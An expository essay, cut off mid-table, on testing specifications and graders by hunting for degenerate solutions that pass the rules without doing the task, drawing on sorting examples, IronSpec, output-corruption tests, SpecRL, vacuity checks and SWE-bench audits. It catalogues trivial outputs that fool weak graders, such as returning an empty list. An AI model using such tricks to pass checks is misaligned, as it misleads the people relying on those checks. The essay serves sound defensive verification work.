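# Testing a specification by searching for unwanted solutions that satisfy it

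## What a weak specification is, and why reading it over is not enough

A specification is a set of rules for accepting or rejecting a piece of work. It can be a logical formula, a test suite, a scoring program or a written rubric. The grader, which many papers call a "verifier", is the program or model that applies the specification to submitted work. A proof checker, such as Dafny, is an especially strict grader for computer programs. It uses proof to check whether a program meets a formal specification for every permitted input, whereas a test suite tries only some inputs.

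Specifications matter more as models take over writing code. *claimcheck* (2026) describes the programmer's job as shifting from how a program should work to what it should do. A proof checker can then establish that the code meets the formal rules. But it has no access to the English requirement behind those rules, so the proof doesn't cover any part of the requirement that the rules omit.

For an input x, let A(x) be the set of outputs that the specification accepts, and let W(x) be the set that the specifier, the person who wrote or approved the rules, wants. The specification is right if the two sets are equal for every input. An output in A(x) but not in W(x) is a false acceptance, and an output in W(x) but not in A(x) is a false rejection. A specification is too weak if it has any false acceptances and too strong if it has any false rejections, and it can be both. A degenerate solution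 is a falsely accepted output, one that satisfies the rules without doing what the specifier wanted.

No tool can compare A with W directly because, as *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) points out, only the user knows what they intended. Proving a program correct doesn't help either. In the set-based terms of *SpecRL* (2026), a Dafny proof shows that everything the program can produce is in the set the specification admits, but it doesn't show what else is in that set.

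(Papers on the subject usually talk of "soundness" and "completeness", and they do not agree on which is which. The Contrapuntal Languages paper calls a formula sound if everything it admits is intended. *Intent Formalization* (2026) calls a specification sound if it rejects no valid implementation, which is the other property. Anyone who goes to the sources has to check each time.)

### Three specifications for sorting a list

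In *IronSpec*, a framework for testing formal specifications, Goldweber, Yu and colleagues use sorting a list of numbers as an example. A first attempt at a specification might require only that the output be in ascending order. For the input [1, 6, 7, 2], that specification accepts [1, 42, 100], which shares only the number 1 with the input. It also accepts the empty list, which has nothing out of order. So a one-line program that always returns the empty list satisfies the specification, and Dafny will prove it correct.

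The fix is to also require that the output contain the same items as the input. Repeats must count, or a program could turn [3, 3, 5] into [3, 5], so the formal version compares multisets, which are sets that track how many times each item appears. Requiring the output to be in order and also equal to the input would make the specification too strong, because only a list that was already in order could pass.

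| Version | Rules | Accepted for [1, 6, 7, 2] | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-only | Ascending order | [1, 2, 6, 7], but also [], [1, 42, 100] and every other ascending list | False acceptance |
| Full | Ascending order; same items as the input | [1, 2, 6, 7] and nothing else | None |
| Too strong | Ascending order; output equals input | Nothing | False rejection |

False rejections tend to get noticed because correct work fails, although the person who notices may first look for the bug in the program or the proof, as Goldweber and colleagues describe. False acceptances are harder to notice because everything passes, so nobody has a reason to look.

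Formal specifications usually have two parts. The precondition is the assumption about the input, and the postcondition is the requirement on the output. (The sorting rules above are all postconditions.) A program may do anything on an input that fails the precondition, so a strict precondition can make the whole specification weak. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) gives an example from binary search, which finds a number in a sorted array. One candidate precondition required every entry to be strictly larger than the one before, which excludes sorted arrays with repeated entries. A program could then return a wrong answer on [2, 2, 5] and still verify. A specification is vacuous if no input meets its precondition or if its postcondition requires nothing, because no program can then fail it.

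Specialists make this sort of mistake too. In *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark with expert reviewers, the original specification for a programming puzzle about tomatoes and cheese constrained the two counts only when the result had two entries. An empty result trivially satisfied those constraints, much as the empty list satisfies the order-only rule.

### The weak specifier

Anyone can see what is wrong with [1, 42, 100] because anyone can sort four numbers in their head. A weak specifier, by contrast, is a person or model that must write or approve a specification for a task it cannot perform itself. An example is a manager who signs off the acceptance tests for a cryptographic library. The manager can read the rules, and so partly understands A(x), but has no independent way to work out W(x).

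*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), a paper on security software that AI coding agents wrote and proved, describes a defect in a routine for FrodoKEM, a cryptographic scheme that comes in several sizes. The routine always packed two bits of message into each coefficient, which is right for the smallest size but wrong for the larger ones. The proof checker discharged every obligation about run-time errors, and the test vectors for the smallest size passed. Only known-answer tests for the larger sizes, with correct outputs fixed in advance, exposed the defect. A reader who doesn't know the FrodoKEM standard can't tell from reading the specification that "two bits" is wrong. According to the paper, the human's main duty is to check the specification against the standard, which a weak specifier cannot do.

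Experts also write weak specifications. In *Finding Specification Blind Spots via Fuzz Testing*, Ji and Xu examined two codebases whose specifications came from dedicated teams with years of training in formal methods. They confirmed 13 blind spots in one and 21 in the other.

### How well people judge rules by reading them

The usual argument for checking a specification by reading it is that specifications are short. A proof may run to thousands of lines, but the specification may fill only a page, which a careful person should be able to check. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested a version of this claim on 62 adults, some with a background in formal methods and some without.

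Each participant judged 30 cases from a pool of 60. Each case showed a game of capture the flag on a grid, with a few rules in signal temporal logic, a notation for constraints over time (for instance, that a player must stay clear of some square throughout the first twenty steps). The blue team could follow any plan that obeyed the rules. Participants had to decide whether blue would always win, meaning that it stayed out of harm, reached the flag and brought it home. They chose between three answers: the specification is valid; invalid because no plan can satisfy it; or invalid because some plan satisfies it and blue still loses. A plan that obeys the rules and loses is a degenerate solution, so participants who correctly chose the third answer had spotted a false acceptance.

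On average, people got 13.6 of 30 right (45%), with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among three answers would give about 33%, so they did learn something from the rules. But half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, higher than the average participant.

More often than not, participants judged valid specifications correctly but misjudged those that allowed blue to lose, and both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suspect that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped there. Neither translating the formulas into English nor drawing them as decision trees made a detectable difference. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little, but the 13 participants who had it were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

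*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), from the same research group, tested whether people judge specifications better when they have to show their work. It gave 55 people ten specifications each, this time with only two possible answers, "valid" or "invalid", so guessing would score 50%. Two of the three groups of participants had to draw three winning routes before answering "valid", or one losing route before answering "invalid". One of those two groups also had software that checked whether the routes obeyed the rules. Overall accuracy was 65%, plus or minus 15. The control group scored 62% and the others 66% and 67%, differences well within what chance could produce, although the people who drew routes spent about twice as long on the task. The earlier bias towards approval did not reappear, as whether a specification was valid no longer predicted whether people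 judged it correctly. The evidence for that bias is therefore weaker than the evidence for low accuracy, though Siu and colleagues did find signs of something similar when they re-analysed older data on a related logic.

I doubt the second experiment shows that looking for bad solutions doesn't work, because the procedure didn't require anyone to look for one. A participant who already leaned towards "valid" had to draw three wins, which doesn't rule out losses. One person, unprompted, took a better approach and imagined a robot that was trying to get caught. If that robot couldn't get caught, only the time limit was left to check. Hurley and colleagues propose training people to find cases that meet the rules but violate the intent, and wonder whether lawyers or forensic accountants would be better at it than logicians.

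Both experiments used a toy game and many novices with brief instruction, and Siu and colleagues decline to apply their numbers to real robots. Reading a specification clearly helps when the readers can do the task. In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) checked 300 machine-generated problem files by hand, each with a specification and a program, and found errors in 21 of them. Attempts to prove the programs correct found one more. In nine cases, two versions of the same rule shared one misunderstanding, so a proof that the versions agreed had succeeded, and only the reviewers caught the error. However, those reviewers were not weak specifiers, and the count covers only the errors that somebody found. *Intent Formalization* describes a Dafny specification that expert reviewers had labelled "strong" before automated checks showed that it allowed wrong outputs.

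### Verified systems with faulty specifications

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) report 16 bugs in three research systems that had machine-checked proofs. The systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each keep data consistent across several servers. In more than eight months of searching, they found no bugs in the distributed protocols themselves. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the proved part to the outside world, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications.

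The IronFleet fault concerned repeated requests. Networks duplicate packets, and clients resend requests when they suspect that a server has crashed, so a server has to recognise repeats and carry out each request only once. IronFleet's server did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the server to switch off the handling of repeats, and the broken version still verified. They also proved, from the specification alone, that a counter application could reach any value after a single operation.

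IronFleet's developers agreed that the specification did not cover the feature but did not consider this a mistake. They said that the guarantee had never included it, that the application could filter out repeats itself, and that they had known about the gap all along. They added a comment to the source code. But the gap had not been obvious to Fonseca and colleagues when they first studied the system, and an application developer who assumed the usual guarantee would have got wrong results from a server with a valid proof.

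The other fault was in a photo-sharing client for Chapar. The client should have checked that whenever a post announced a photo, the photo was there. Instead the check repeated the condition of the branch it stood in, so it was always true and could catch nothing. Neither fault made the existing software misbehave. They only meant that a worse version would have passed. (Goldweber and colleagues later found ten more specification bugs across six verified systems.)

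### One degenerate solution is enough

The seven-line patch proved what the IronFleet specification allowed, which a reader's suspicion could not do. A specification is too weak if there is an input x and an output y such that y is in A(x) but not in W(x). One such pair is enough to prove the weakness, and anyone can run the grader to confirm that y passes. Proving that a specification is not too weak is harder because the claim covers every input and output, and no finite number of failed attempts can establish it. If a hundred attempts to cheat all fail, the rules may be good, or the person cheating may have lacked imagination. Ji and Xu say their own tool cannot guarantee that a specification has no gaps but can raise confidence that it has no obvious ones. How much confidence should rise depends on the quality of the search, and a statistical bound holds only for the kind of attempts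 used to calculate it.

*DafnyCert* (2026) partly avoids this problem by calling a specification weak if two programs that both verify return different outputs for the same valid input, and strong if no such pair exists. This definition doesn't require anyone to know W(x). A correct sorting program and the empty-list program both satisfy the order-only rule but return different outputs for [1, 6, 7, 2], so the rule is weak. Tools can sometimes prove that a specification is strong. But the definition doesn't depend on what the specifier intended. If the specifier wanted ascending order, a rule requiring the same items in *descending* order would still count as strong. A rule that deliberately accepts any shortest route would count as weak, even though it is what the specifier wanted.

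The search also gives a weak specifier an easier question to answer. Nobody can survey every output that a rule accepts, but a person who could never write a sorting program can see that an empty list is not their list in order. In older data that Siu and colleagues re-analysed, people who judged whether one particular sequence of events satisfied a formula did better than the capture-the-flag players did on whole specifications. This is at best weak evidence that single cases are easier to judge, because the people in the older data had training in logic and only two answers to choose from.

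The steps of the search are ordered roughly by how much effort they take. The first is to check that the specification rejects known bad work and accepts reference solutions, which are already known to be right. Rejecting the bad work matters more; *SWE-Proof* (2026) holds that a specification that only accepts the reference solution has established almost nothing. The next step is to try trivial solutions, such as the empty list, and then mutants, which are copies of a program or specification with one small deliberate change. A mutant that still passes, called a surviving mutant, points to a possible gap unless it is an equivalent mutant, which behaves exactly like the original. The specification's mutation score is the share of mutants it rejects.

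Next, an attacker (a person, model or optimiser) is told to satisfy the specification without doing the task. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of tasks, in which it succeeds. Someone must then judge whatever passed, because not all of it will be degenerate. In *SWE-Proof*, one of the twenty candidates submitted against the specification passed verification, and it was a legitimate alternative solution. The next step is to repair the specification and search again, since a repair can overshoot, as the third sorting specification did. Once a round has found nothing, the last step is to estimate confidence.

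## Checking the rules against known good and bad examples

The simplest test of a specification is to run it on work that the specifier already knows to be right or wrong. Each example pairs an input x with an output. In a good example the output belongs to W(x), the set the specifier wants, and in a bad example it doesn't. The grader applies the specification to every example, which gives two error rates:

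- False rejection rate = good examples rejected ÷ all good examples
- False acceptance rate = bad examples accepted ÷ all bad examples

The specifier should report the rate of good examples accepted and the rate of bad examples rejected separately, because a useless specification can score perfectly on either one. *Spec-Harness* (2026), a framework for assessing machine-written specifications, measures them separately because a postcondition that requires nothing accepts every good example. Likewise, a postcondition that nothing can meet rejects every bad example. A single accuracy figure can hide these failures, since a specification that accepts everything would be right 90% of the time on a set of 90 good examples and 10 bad ones.

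Preconditions need their own check, because a good example whose input fails the precondition passes regardless of its output. *Spec-Harness* counts these cases separately. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes test cases alongside each specification. The system checks that each test case's input meets the precondition and that its output meets the postcondition.

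### Ten examples for the sorting rules

The table below shows the results of applying five versions of the sorting specification to four good examples and six bad ones. The order-only, full and too-strong versions were described earlier. The items-only version requires the same items, including repeats, in any order. The order-and-values version requires ascending order and the same distinct values, but ignores repeats. Bold marks an error.

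| Example | Input | Output | Order-only | Items-only | Order-and-values | Full | Too strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | [1, 6, 7, 2] | [1, 2, 6, 7] | accept | accept | accept | accept | **reject** |
| Good | [5, 3, 3] | [3, 3, 5] | accept | accept | accept | accept | **reject** |
| Good | [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 3] | accept | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| Good | [] | [] | accept | accept | accept | accept | accept |
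| Bad | [1, 6, 7, 2] | [] | **accept** | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| Bad | [1, 6, 7, 2] | [1, 42, 100] | **accept** | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| Bad | [1, 6, 7, 2] | [1, 2, 6] | **accept** | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| Bad | [5, 3, 3] | [3, 5] | **accept** | reject | **accept** | reject | reject |
| Bad | [1, 6, 7, 2] | [7, 6, 2, 1] | reject | **accept** | reject | reject | reject |
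| Bad | [1, 6, 7, 2] | [1, 6, 7, 2] | reject | **accept** | reject | reject | reject |
| False rejection rate | | | 0/4 | 0/4 | 0/4 | 0/4 | 2/4 |
| False acceptance rate | | | 4/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 | 0/6 | 0/6 |

The results depend heavily on which examples the specifier included. Without the [3, 5] example, the order-and-values version would make no errors and look as good as the full one. If the only good examples were the empty list and [1, 2, 3], which are already in order, the too-strong version would also make no errors. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* points out that rejecting a corrupted output shows only that the specification catches at least one wrong output. Similarly, *Intent Formalization* notes that a specification that accepts a handful of good examples may still reject valid outputs for other inputs.

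The rates also don't estimate how often a specification will go wrong in use, because they depend on which examples someone chose. Adding ten more lists in descending order would lower the order-only version's false acceptance rate from 4/6 to 4/16 without changing the rule. The specifier can use the list of errors instead, since each error shows something the rules get wrong.

### Where a weak specifier can get examples

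This test needs only some inputs with known answers, and a weak specifier can get those in several ways even if it can't do the task in general.

Past cases are the obvious source of examples. A manager buying a cryptographic library can use published test vectors, and a company replacing a payroll system can use years of undisputed payslips. Past failures are just as useful. The Contrapuntal Languages paper took wrong answers that people had submitted to programming problems and added variants written by a language model.

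Small instances are another source of known examples. Someone who can't plan a delivery route for 200 stops can list all 24 orders for four stops and pick the shortest. But some faults appear only in larger cases, as with the FrodoKEM routine described earlier.

The specifier can also start with an answer and build a problem from it. Shuffling an ordered list gives a sorting problem with a known solution, and multiplying two large primes gives a factoring problem that the specifier couldn't have solved otherwise. This method can produce inputs of any size, but they may not resemble those found in practice.

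These methods mostly supply good examples. The easiest way to get bad ones is to corrupt the good ones, for instance by dropping an item from a sorted list.

### Lahiri's method

Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, automated output corruption as a test for Dafny specifications. These specifications can contain conditions that a program can't evaluate at run time, such as a claim about all integers, so he used the proof checker instead. For each test, his tool writes a tiny program that sets the input and output to the known values, then checks whether Dafny can prove that the postcondition holds. If it can, the tool alters the output and checks whether the proof now fails. The score is the share of altered outputs for which the proof fails, which equals one minus the false acceptance rate.

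The tool alters outputs in simple ways. It flips true and false, adds or subtracts a random number between 1 and 10, replaces a character in a string or appends one, and drops or inserts an element in an array. It produces up to five altered outputs for each test.

One specification in Lahiri's study was for finding the elements that two arrays share. For [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the expected answer is [4, 5]. GPT-4 wrote two rules: every element of the result must be in both arrays, and the result must contain no repeats. Human reviewers labelled the specification "strong", but Lahiri's tool scored it 0.6 because Dafny could also prove the rules for [4] alone and for [5] alone. The rules did not require the result to contain *all* the shared elements. Replacing a one-way implication ("if it is in the result, it is in both arrays") with a two-way one fixed the specification.

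The dataset had 153 labelled specifications, and the tool could handle 64 of them. With a few exceptions, those labelled strong scored above 0.66 and those labelled weak scored below it. Besides the shared-elements case, at least two more specifications labelled strong were weaker than their labels. One was meant to specify the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, but it required only that the result be no smaller than any such difference, so any large enough number would pass.

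The good examples also exposed a misreading by GPT-4 that a person skimming the formula could easily share. The task was to remove every value that occurs more than once, which would turn [1, 2, 2, 3] into [1, 3], but GPT-4's specification kept one copy of each value. In a few other cases the example was wrong. Whoever copied the tests into Dafny had entered 25 as the cube of 5, so a correct specification failed. A specification's failure on a good example is therefore a reason to check the example as well as the specification.

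The method has a gap, because a failed proof normally doesn't show whether the claim is false or the checker just couldn't find a proof. Lahiri responds that the tool alters an output only after Dafny has proved the claim for the original output, and that since the two claims differ in a single value, the same reasoning should work if the altered claim is true. This is plausible, but he offers it as a conjecture. *Spec-Harness* is stricter and does not treat a failed proof of acceptance as enough.

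### When a corrupted answer is still right

When an input has several valid outputs, corrupting one of them can produce another. For the shared-elements task, [5, 4] is as correct as [4, 5]. Lahiri's tool only drops or inserts elements in arrays, so it would never swap the two. But a tool that reordered arrays would produce [5, 4] and report a correct specification as weak for accepting it. Someone who trusted that report would tighten the specification until it rejected correct answers.

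*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that is too strong. The task is to find a value in an array and return an index where it occurs, or −1 if it is absent. In [3, 2, 1, 3], the value 3 occurs at positions 0 and 3, and either is a correct answer. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a specification that allowed only the first position. The proof still succeeded because the code happened to return the first position.

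*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* defines correctness so that several outputs can be intended, but each test case records only one. It looks for false acceptances by sampling outputs at random, then making small changes to the recorded output, and checking whether any other output satisfies the postcondition. When several answers are valid, an output found this way may be correct, so someone still has to check it.

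Faria and colleagues' test avoids the problem by stating every right answer. In the search example, it asserts that the result is 0 or 3, and Dafny has to prove this from the specification alone. If the specification also allows −7, as another of Claude's attempts did, the proof fails. The test covers every wrong output for that input, whereas corruption tries only a few. To catch rules that are too strong, they add assertions that shouldn't hold, such as "the result is 0", and treat a successful proof as an error.

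When generated specifications for 110 programs were compared with expert ones, four were not equivalent. One had an overly strong postcondition, and three had preconditions that allowed more inputs than the English description did. After the assertions that should fail were added, the model produced correct versions of all four. The method requires the specifier to know every right answer for each test input, not just one. Otherwise it is safer to corrupt outputs only in ways that can't produce another right answer, or to inspect each corrupted output that passes.

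### Rejection rate as a training reward

*SpecRL* uses output corruption to train language models to write Dafny specifications for existing programs. A language model proposes inputs, the program runs on them to produce outputs, and the model then suggests wrong outputs that a weak specification might accept.

One of its examples is a program that returns the largest number in an array, or −1 if the array is empty. For [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the right output is 5, and the corrupted outputs are 14 (the sum), 100 and 3. A fourth corrupted output is 99 for the empty array. A specification that requires a non-empty array and a result no smaller than any entry rejects only the 3, so it scores 1/4. It accepts 14 and 100 because both are large enough, and it accepts 99 because the empty array fails the precondition, which leaves the output unconstrained. A better specification has no precondition and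 also requires the result to be one of the entries whenever the array isn't empty. It scores 3/4 because it still accepts 99, since it has no rule for empty arrays.

Half of the training reward comes from the share of corrupted outputs that the specification rejects. The other half comes from producing code that can be extracted, compiled and verified. Vacuous specifications get no reward.

A graded score can keep improving a specification after comparison with a reference has stopped helping. In one example, a program reports whether a list contains an item with a given name. The dataset's reference specification required only that an answer of "true" be justified, so a program that always answered "false" would satisfy it. This specification rejected 2 of 8 corrupted outputs. A rival training method rewarded specifications for being provably at least as strong as the reference. It gave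 full reward to a specification that checked for missed matches only in the first position, which rejected 5 of the 8. SpecRL's model produced the complete specification, which rejected all 8.

On a set of harder programs from programming contests, the largest model's average rejection rate rose from 18.2% to 24.3%, and the share of its attempts that verified nearly doubled, to 10.4%. Both figures are still low. The 58,256 corrupted outputs cost about $250 in model fees.

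The most informative experiment removed the reward for verification. Verification serves the same purpose here as the good examples, because it establishes that the specification accepts the program's actual outputs. Without that reward, the rejection rate for a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 22.2% to 29.4%, but the share of attempts that verified fell below its level before training. The model had learned to write rules that rejected many wrong outputs but that the program often couldn't be proved to meet, as one should expect from optimising the false acceptance rate alone.

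SpecRL avoids the problem of several valid answers by using only deterministic programs and treating any output the program can't produce as wrong. This measures how closely a specification describes the program, which may not be what the user wants. For example, if the search program above always returns the first position, a correct specification would score lower for accepting "3", an answer the program can't produce but the user would accept.

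### Bad examples from faulty programs

Random corruption can produce outputs that no plausible program would return. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead got their bad examples from faulty programs. They took correct Python solutions to the 164 problems in HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks, changed operators in them, and kept the outputs that differed from the correct ones. (Mutating a program and testing the whole program against the rules is a separate technique.) This gave ten bad examples per problem. The good examples, an average of 756 per problem, came from an existing collection.

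Six language models wrote specifications for Rocq, a proof assistant. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with 46 specifications that provably accepted every good example. Across all six models, no specification that passed this test was found to accept a bad example.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the wide range of good examples kept the specifications precise and that simple problems leave little room for loose ones. The second explanation is more convincing, because a rule that requires nothing would pass any number of good examples. The procedure may also have missed some false acceptances, because nobody attempted a proof if a language model had first judged that the specification didn't accept the bad example.

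The figure of 46 out of 164 doesn't show that the other 118 specifications were wrong. Many had syntax errors, but the difficulty of proving results also lowered the count. When Yang and colleagues ran the good examples against specifications that human experts had written and cross-checked, the best model could prove that every good example was accepted for only 50 of the 164. Most of those failures were presumably due to the prover rather than the rules.

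### Unit tests for rules

IronSpec partly addresses the ambiguity of failed proofs with what Goldweber and colleagues call "spec-testing proofs". These work like unit tests, the small tests that programmers write for individual pieces of code. Each one is a short claim about what the specification does with a particular input and output, or with a range of them, and Dafny can try to prove it before any program exists.

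Suppose the tester claims that the sorting specification rejects the output [42, 500] for the input [42, 1, 500], as it should, because the 1 is missing. If the specification only requires the output to be in order, Dafny can't prove this claim. The tester then asks Dafny to prove that the specification *accepts* the output. This proof succeeds, which establishes a false acceptance. If Dafny can't prove either claim, the proof probably needs extra steps, and the tester doesn't yet know whether the specification accepts the output.

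The tests cover all four ways that a precondition or postcondition can misjudge an example:

| Part of the specification | Should accept | Should reject |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | Valid inputs ("usefulness") | Invalid inputs ("provability") |
| Postcondition | Right outputs ("provability") | Wrong outputs ("correctness") |

Goldweber and colleagues wrote five small specifications, including sorting, binary search and an auction contract, and deliberately introduced faults into them. About half the faulty versions were too strong and half too weak. They wrote 70 of these proofs for the specifications, and the proofs exposed the faults in every case. Only 30% of the proofs needed any help beyond the claim itself, and those needed 1.7 extra lines on average.

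In the sorting example, 21 proofs were run against ten faulty specifications, and together they caught every fault. Two of the proofs caught none, because they tested cases so trivial that all ten faulty specifications handled them correctly. Some faults got past all the tests for wrong outputs and others got past all the tests for right ones, so both kinds were needed. But the same people wrote the tests and planted the faults, so the perfect detection rate is weak evidence that the tests would catch faults nobody knows of.

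The better evidence comes from QBFT, a protocol that lets computers in an Ethereum network agree on the next block even if some of them are malicious. Its verified specification included a model of what an attacker could do, and Goldweber and colleagues found three errors there:

- The attacker could forward signed approvals taken from some kinds of message but not from others. A real attacker could copy them from any message it received, so this made the attacker too weak.
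- The attacker could put an honest participant's signed approval into a proposal without ever having received it. This amounts to forging a signature, which the protocol assumes nobody can do.
- A function for creating new blocks had so few constraints that even an honest participant could immediately send a block with a full set of approvals.

The overall safety proof passed because these errors cancelled out. The restriction on forwarding kept the attacker from exploiting the approvals that the looser rules allowed. When Goldweber and colleagues corrected only the forwarding rule, the safety proof failed, and they constructed a concrete safety violation. QBFT's authors confirmed all three errors.

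Goldweber and colleagues were not experts in QBFT, but they knew that an attacker in this sort of protocol may do anything except break the cryptography. That was enough to write examples of moves the model should permit and moves it should forbid. A weak specifier can sometimes do this too, though a full set of tests for the larger systems took up to several days.

### The cost of skipping the good examples

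A specification built around one correct solution may reject all the others. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark that scores language models on fixing software, has this weakness. Each task comes from a real issue in an open-source Python project and the change a person made to resolve it. The model is given the issue but not the tests. Its fix must pass tests that failed before the person's change and passed after it, as well as older tests that should keep passing. The person's fix passes by design, but the procedure doesn't require anyone to try a second correct fix.

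In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, with three reviewing each one, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500, chosen because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six engineers review each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had flawed tests that reject working solutions.

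In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details of the original code. One task for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, had tests that import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description doesn't mention that name, so a working fix that organises the code differently fails before the tests start. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, a task for the mathematics library SymPy came from a change that resolved three issues, and the tests cover all three although the description covers only one.

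The 59.4% applies to tasks that a strong model kept failing, where false rejections would be most common. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500, and the audit gives no figure for the remaining 362.

False rejections also change what a passing score means. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. When the rules reject most correct work, a model that has seen the reference solution has an advantage over one that can do the task but hasn't seen the solution.

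OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with tasks from a similar source, and audited it later the same year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents reviewed these tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken. A separate group of engineers, with five assigned to each task, judged 249 broken.

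This audit also looked for false acceptances, where tests check too little and pass incomplete fixes. The engineers and the agents disagreed most about these, with the engineers naming them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. The other three main faults were overly strict tests, prompts that left out requirements, and prompts that pointed towards the wrong behaviour. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

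## Trying the trivial solutions first

Known examples test a specification only on work that somebody has already collected and labelled. The next step needs no collection. The specifier submits work that involves no effort and sees whether the grader passes it. The same short list of candidates suits almost any task:

| Candidate | For a sorting task | What a pass reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Exit without producing any output | The rules look for damage or a crash, but not for a result |
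| Return the empty output | [] | Nothing requires the output to contain anything |
| Return a constant | Always [0] | The answer doesn't have to fit the question |
| Ignore the input | Random numbers in ascending order | The rules check the form of the output but not its connection with the input |
| Copy the input | [1, 6, 7, 2], unchanged | The rules protect the material but don't require the work |
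| Always report an error | "Cannot sort this list" | The rules allow failure without limiting when |
| Delete the hard part | A sorting program without the step that moves items | No rule or test exercises the missing part |
| Return everything | Every possible ordering, one after another | The rules look for the right answer and ignore whatever surrounds it |

This step comes early because it takes no skill at the task. The manager who must approve acceptance tests for a cryptographic library can't write an encryption routine, but anyone who can program can write a function that returns a single zero byte. The result is usually easy to judge too, since a person who knows no cryptography can see that one zero byte can't be the encrypted form of every message. Each candidate is a few lines long and takes one run of the grader to test, so trying these first avoids paying an attacker to discover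 that a trivial solution, such as the empty list, passes.

Returning an empty list is correct when the input is empty, and copying the input is correct when it is already sorted, so passing on those inputs is not evidence of a weak specification. This matters less with a proof checker, which covers every permitted input. With a test suite, it helps to record the share of tests each candidate passes, as well as whether it passes them all.

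On the input [1, 6, 7, 2], the order-only sorting rule accepts the empty list, the constant and the ascending random numbers. The items-only rule rejects all of those but accepts the copy. The order-and-values rule rejects every candidate in the table but is still too weak, because it accepts [3, 5] for the input [5, 3, 3]. Passing this step shows only that a specification excludes the candidates on the list.

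### Rules that nothing can fail

A vacuous specification accepts every program, trivial ones included, and there is a standard test for it. The tester adds a claim that is plainly false, such as 1 = 2, and asks the proof checker to derive it from the rules. For a precondition P, the claim to prove is:

for every input x, if P(x) holds, then false.

Nothing makes "false" true, so this claim can hold only if P(x) never does. Suppose that someone adapts a binary search to find duplicated numbers. The precondition requires the array to be strictly ascending, as in the faulty example described earlier, and also to contain the number k at least twice. Each condition sounds reasonable, but no array meets both, so any program would verify. In Dafny, the test takes four lines:

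```
lemma VacuityTest(a: seq<int>, k: int)
  requires Precondition(a, k)
  ensures false
{ }
```

If Dafny proves this, no input can satisfy the precondition. A failed proof is inconclusive, as before, but one real input that meets the precondition, such as any good example from the previous step, shows that it can be satisfied.

To detect a postcondition that requires nothing, the checker tries to prove a different claim, that the postcondition holds for every permitted input and *every* output, right or wrong. If the proof succeeds, the postcondition can't reject any output. This test would expose a postcondition that only requires the output to equal itself, and the always-true check in Chapar's photo-sharing client.

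A single vacuous clause can go unnoticed among many sound ones. Goldweber and colleagues report that in January 2022 Notional Finance found a flaw in a verified smart contract, a program that handles money on a blockchain, that allowed the same funds to be spent twice. The contract was already in use, and manual inspection had missed the problem. Part of the specification was vacuous, so the proof would succeed even if the program was faulty.

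Testing for vacuity comes from hardware verification. Engineers use model checking to examine every possible behaviour of a design and see whether a formula always holds. A typical formula is "every request eventually gets a response". If a faulty design never issues a request, the formula holds and the check passes.

Beer and colleagues, at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, proposed a test for this in 1997. The test replaces one part of the formula with "true" or "false" and runs the model checker again. If the engineer replaces "gets a response" with "false", the formula becomes "if there is a request, then false", which is the false claim from before. A design that passes this version never issues a request, so it passed the original formula only because there were no requests to respond to. Each part of the formula needs its own runs, so longer formulas need more of them.

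Beer and colleagues reported that typically 20% of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumptions about the environment. The 20% figure comes from first runs at one laboratory, so it may not apply to specifications in general.

"Always" turned out to be too strong. In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues cite studies reporting that engineers do not consider every vacuity they find a problem. They add that a user may wait a long time for results that don't interest her. Ben-David and Kupferman similarly observe in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that users value many of the results highly and dismiss others as meaningless. A weak specifier may not be able to tell which results matter, and will have to ask someone who knows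 the design.

(Vacuity in this hardware sense depends on the design as well as the rule. "Every request eventually gets a response" is a perfectly good rule that happens to have no force in a design without requests. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* deals with formulas that are vacuous in every system. It shows that these are exactly the formulas that someone could change into a simpler one with the same meaning, so an engineer can look for them before any design exists.)

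### Outputs that the rules never mention

Some weaknesses are visible from which variables the rules mention, without any proof. IronSpec includes an "automatic sanity checker" that looks for these. It is about 300 lines of code, and it goes through the syntax of a Dafny specification and raises four kinds of flag:

| Severity | Condition |
|---|---|
| High | No postcondition depends on any of the input |
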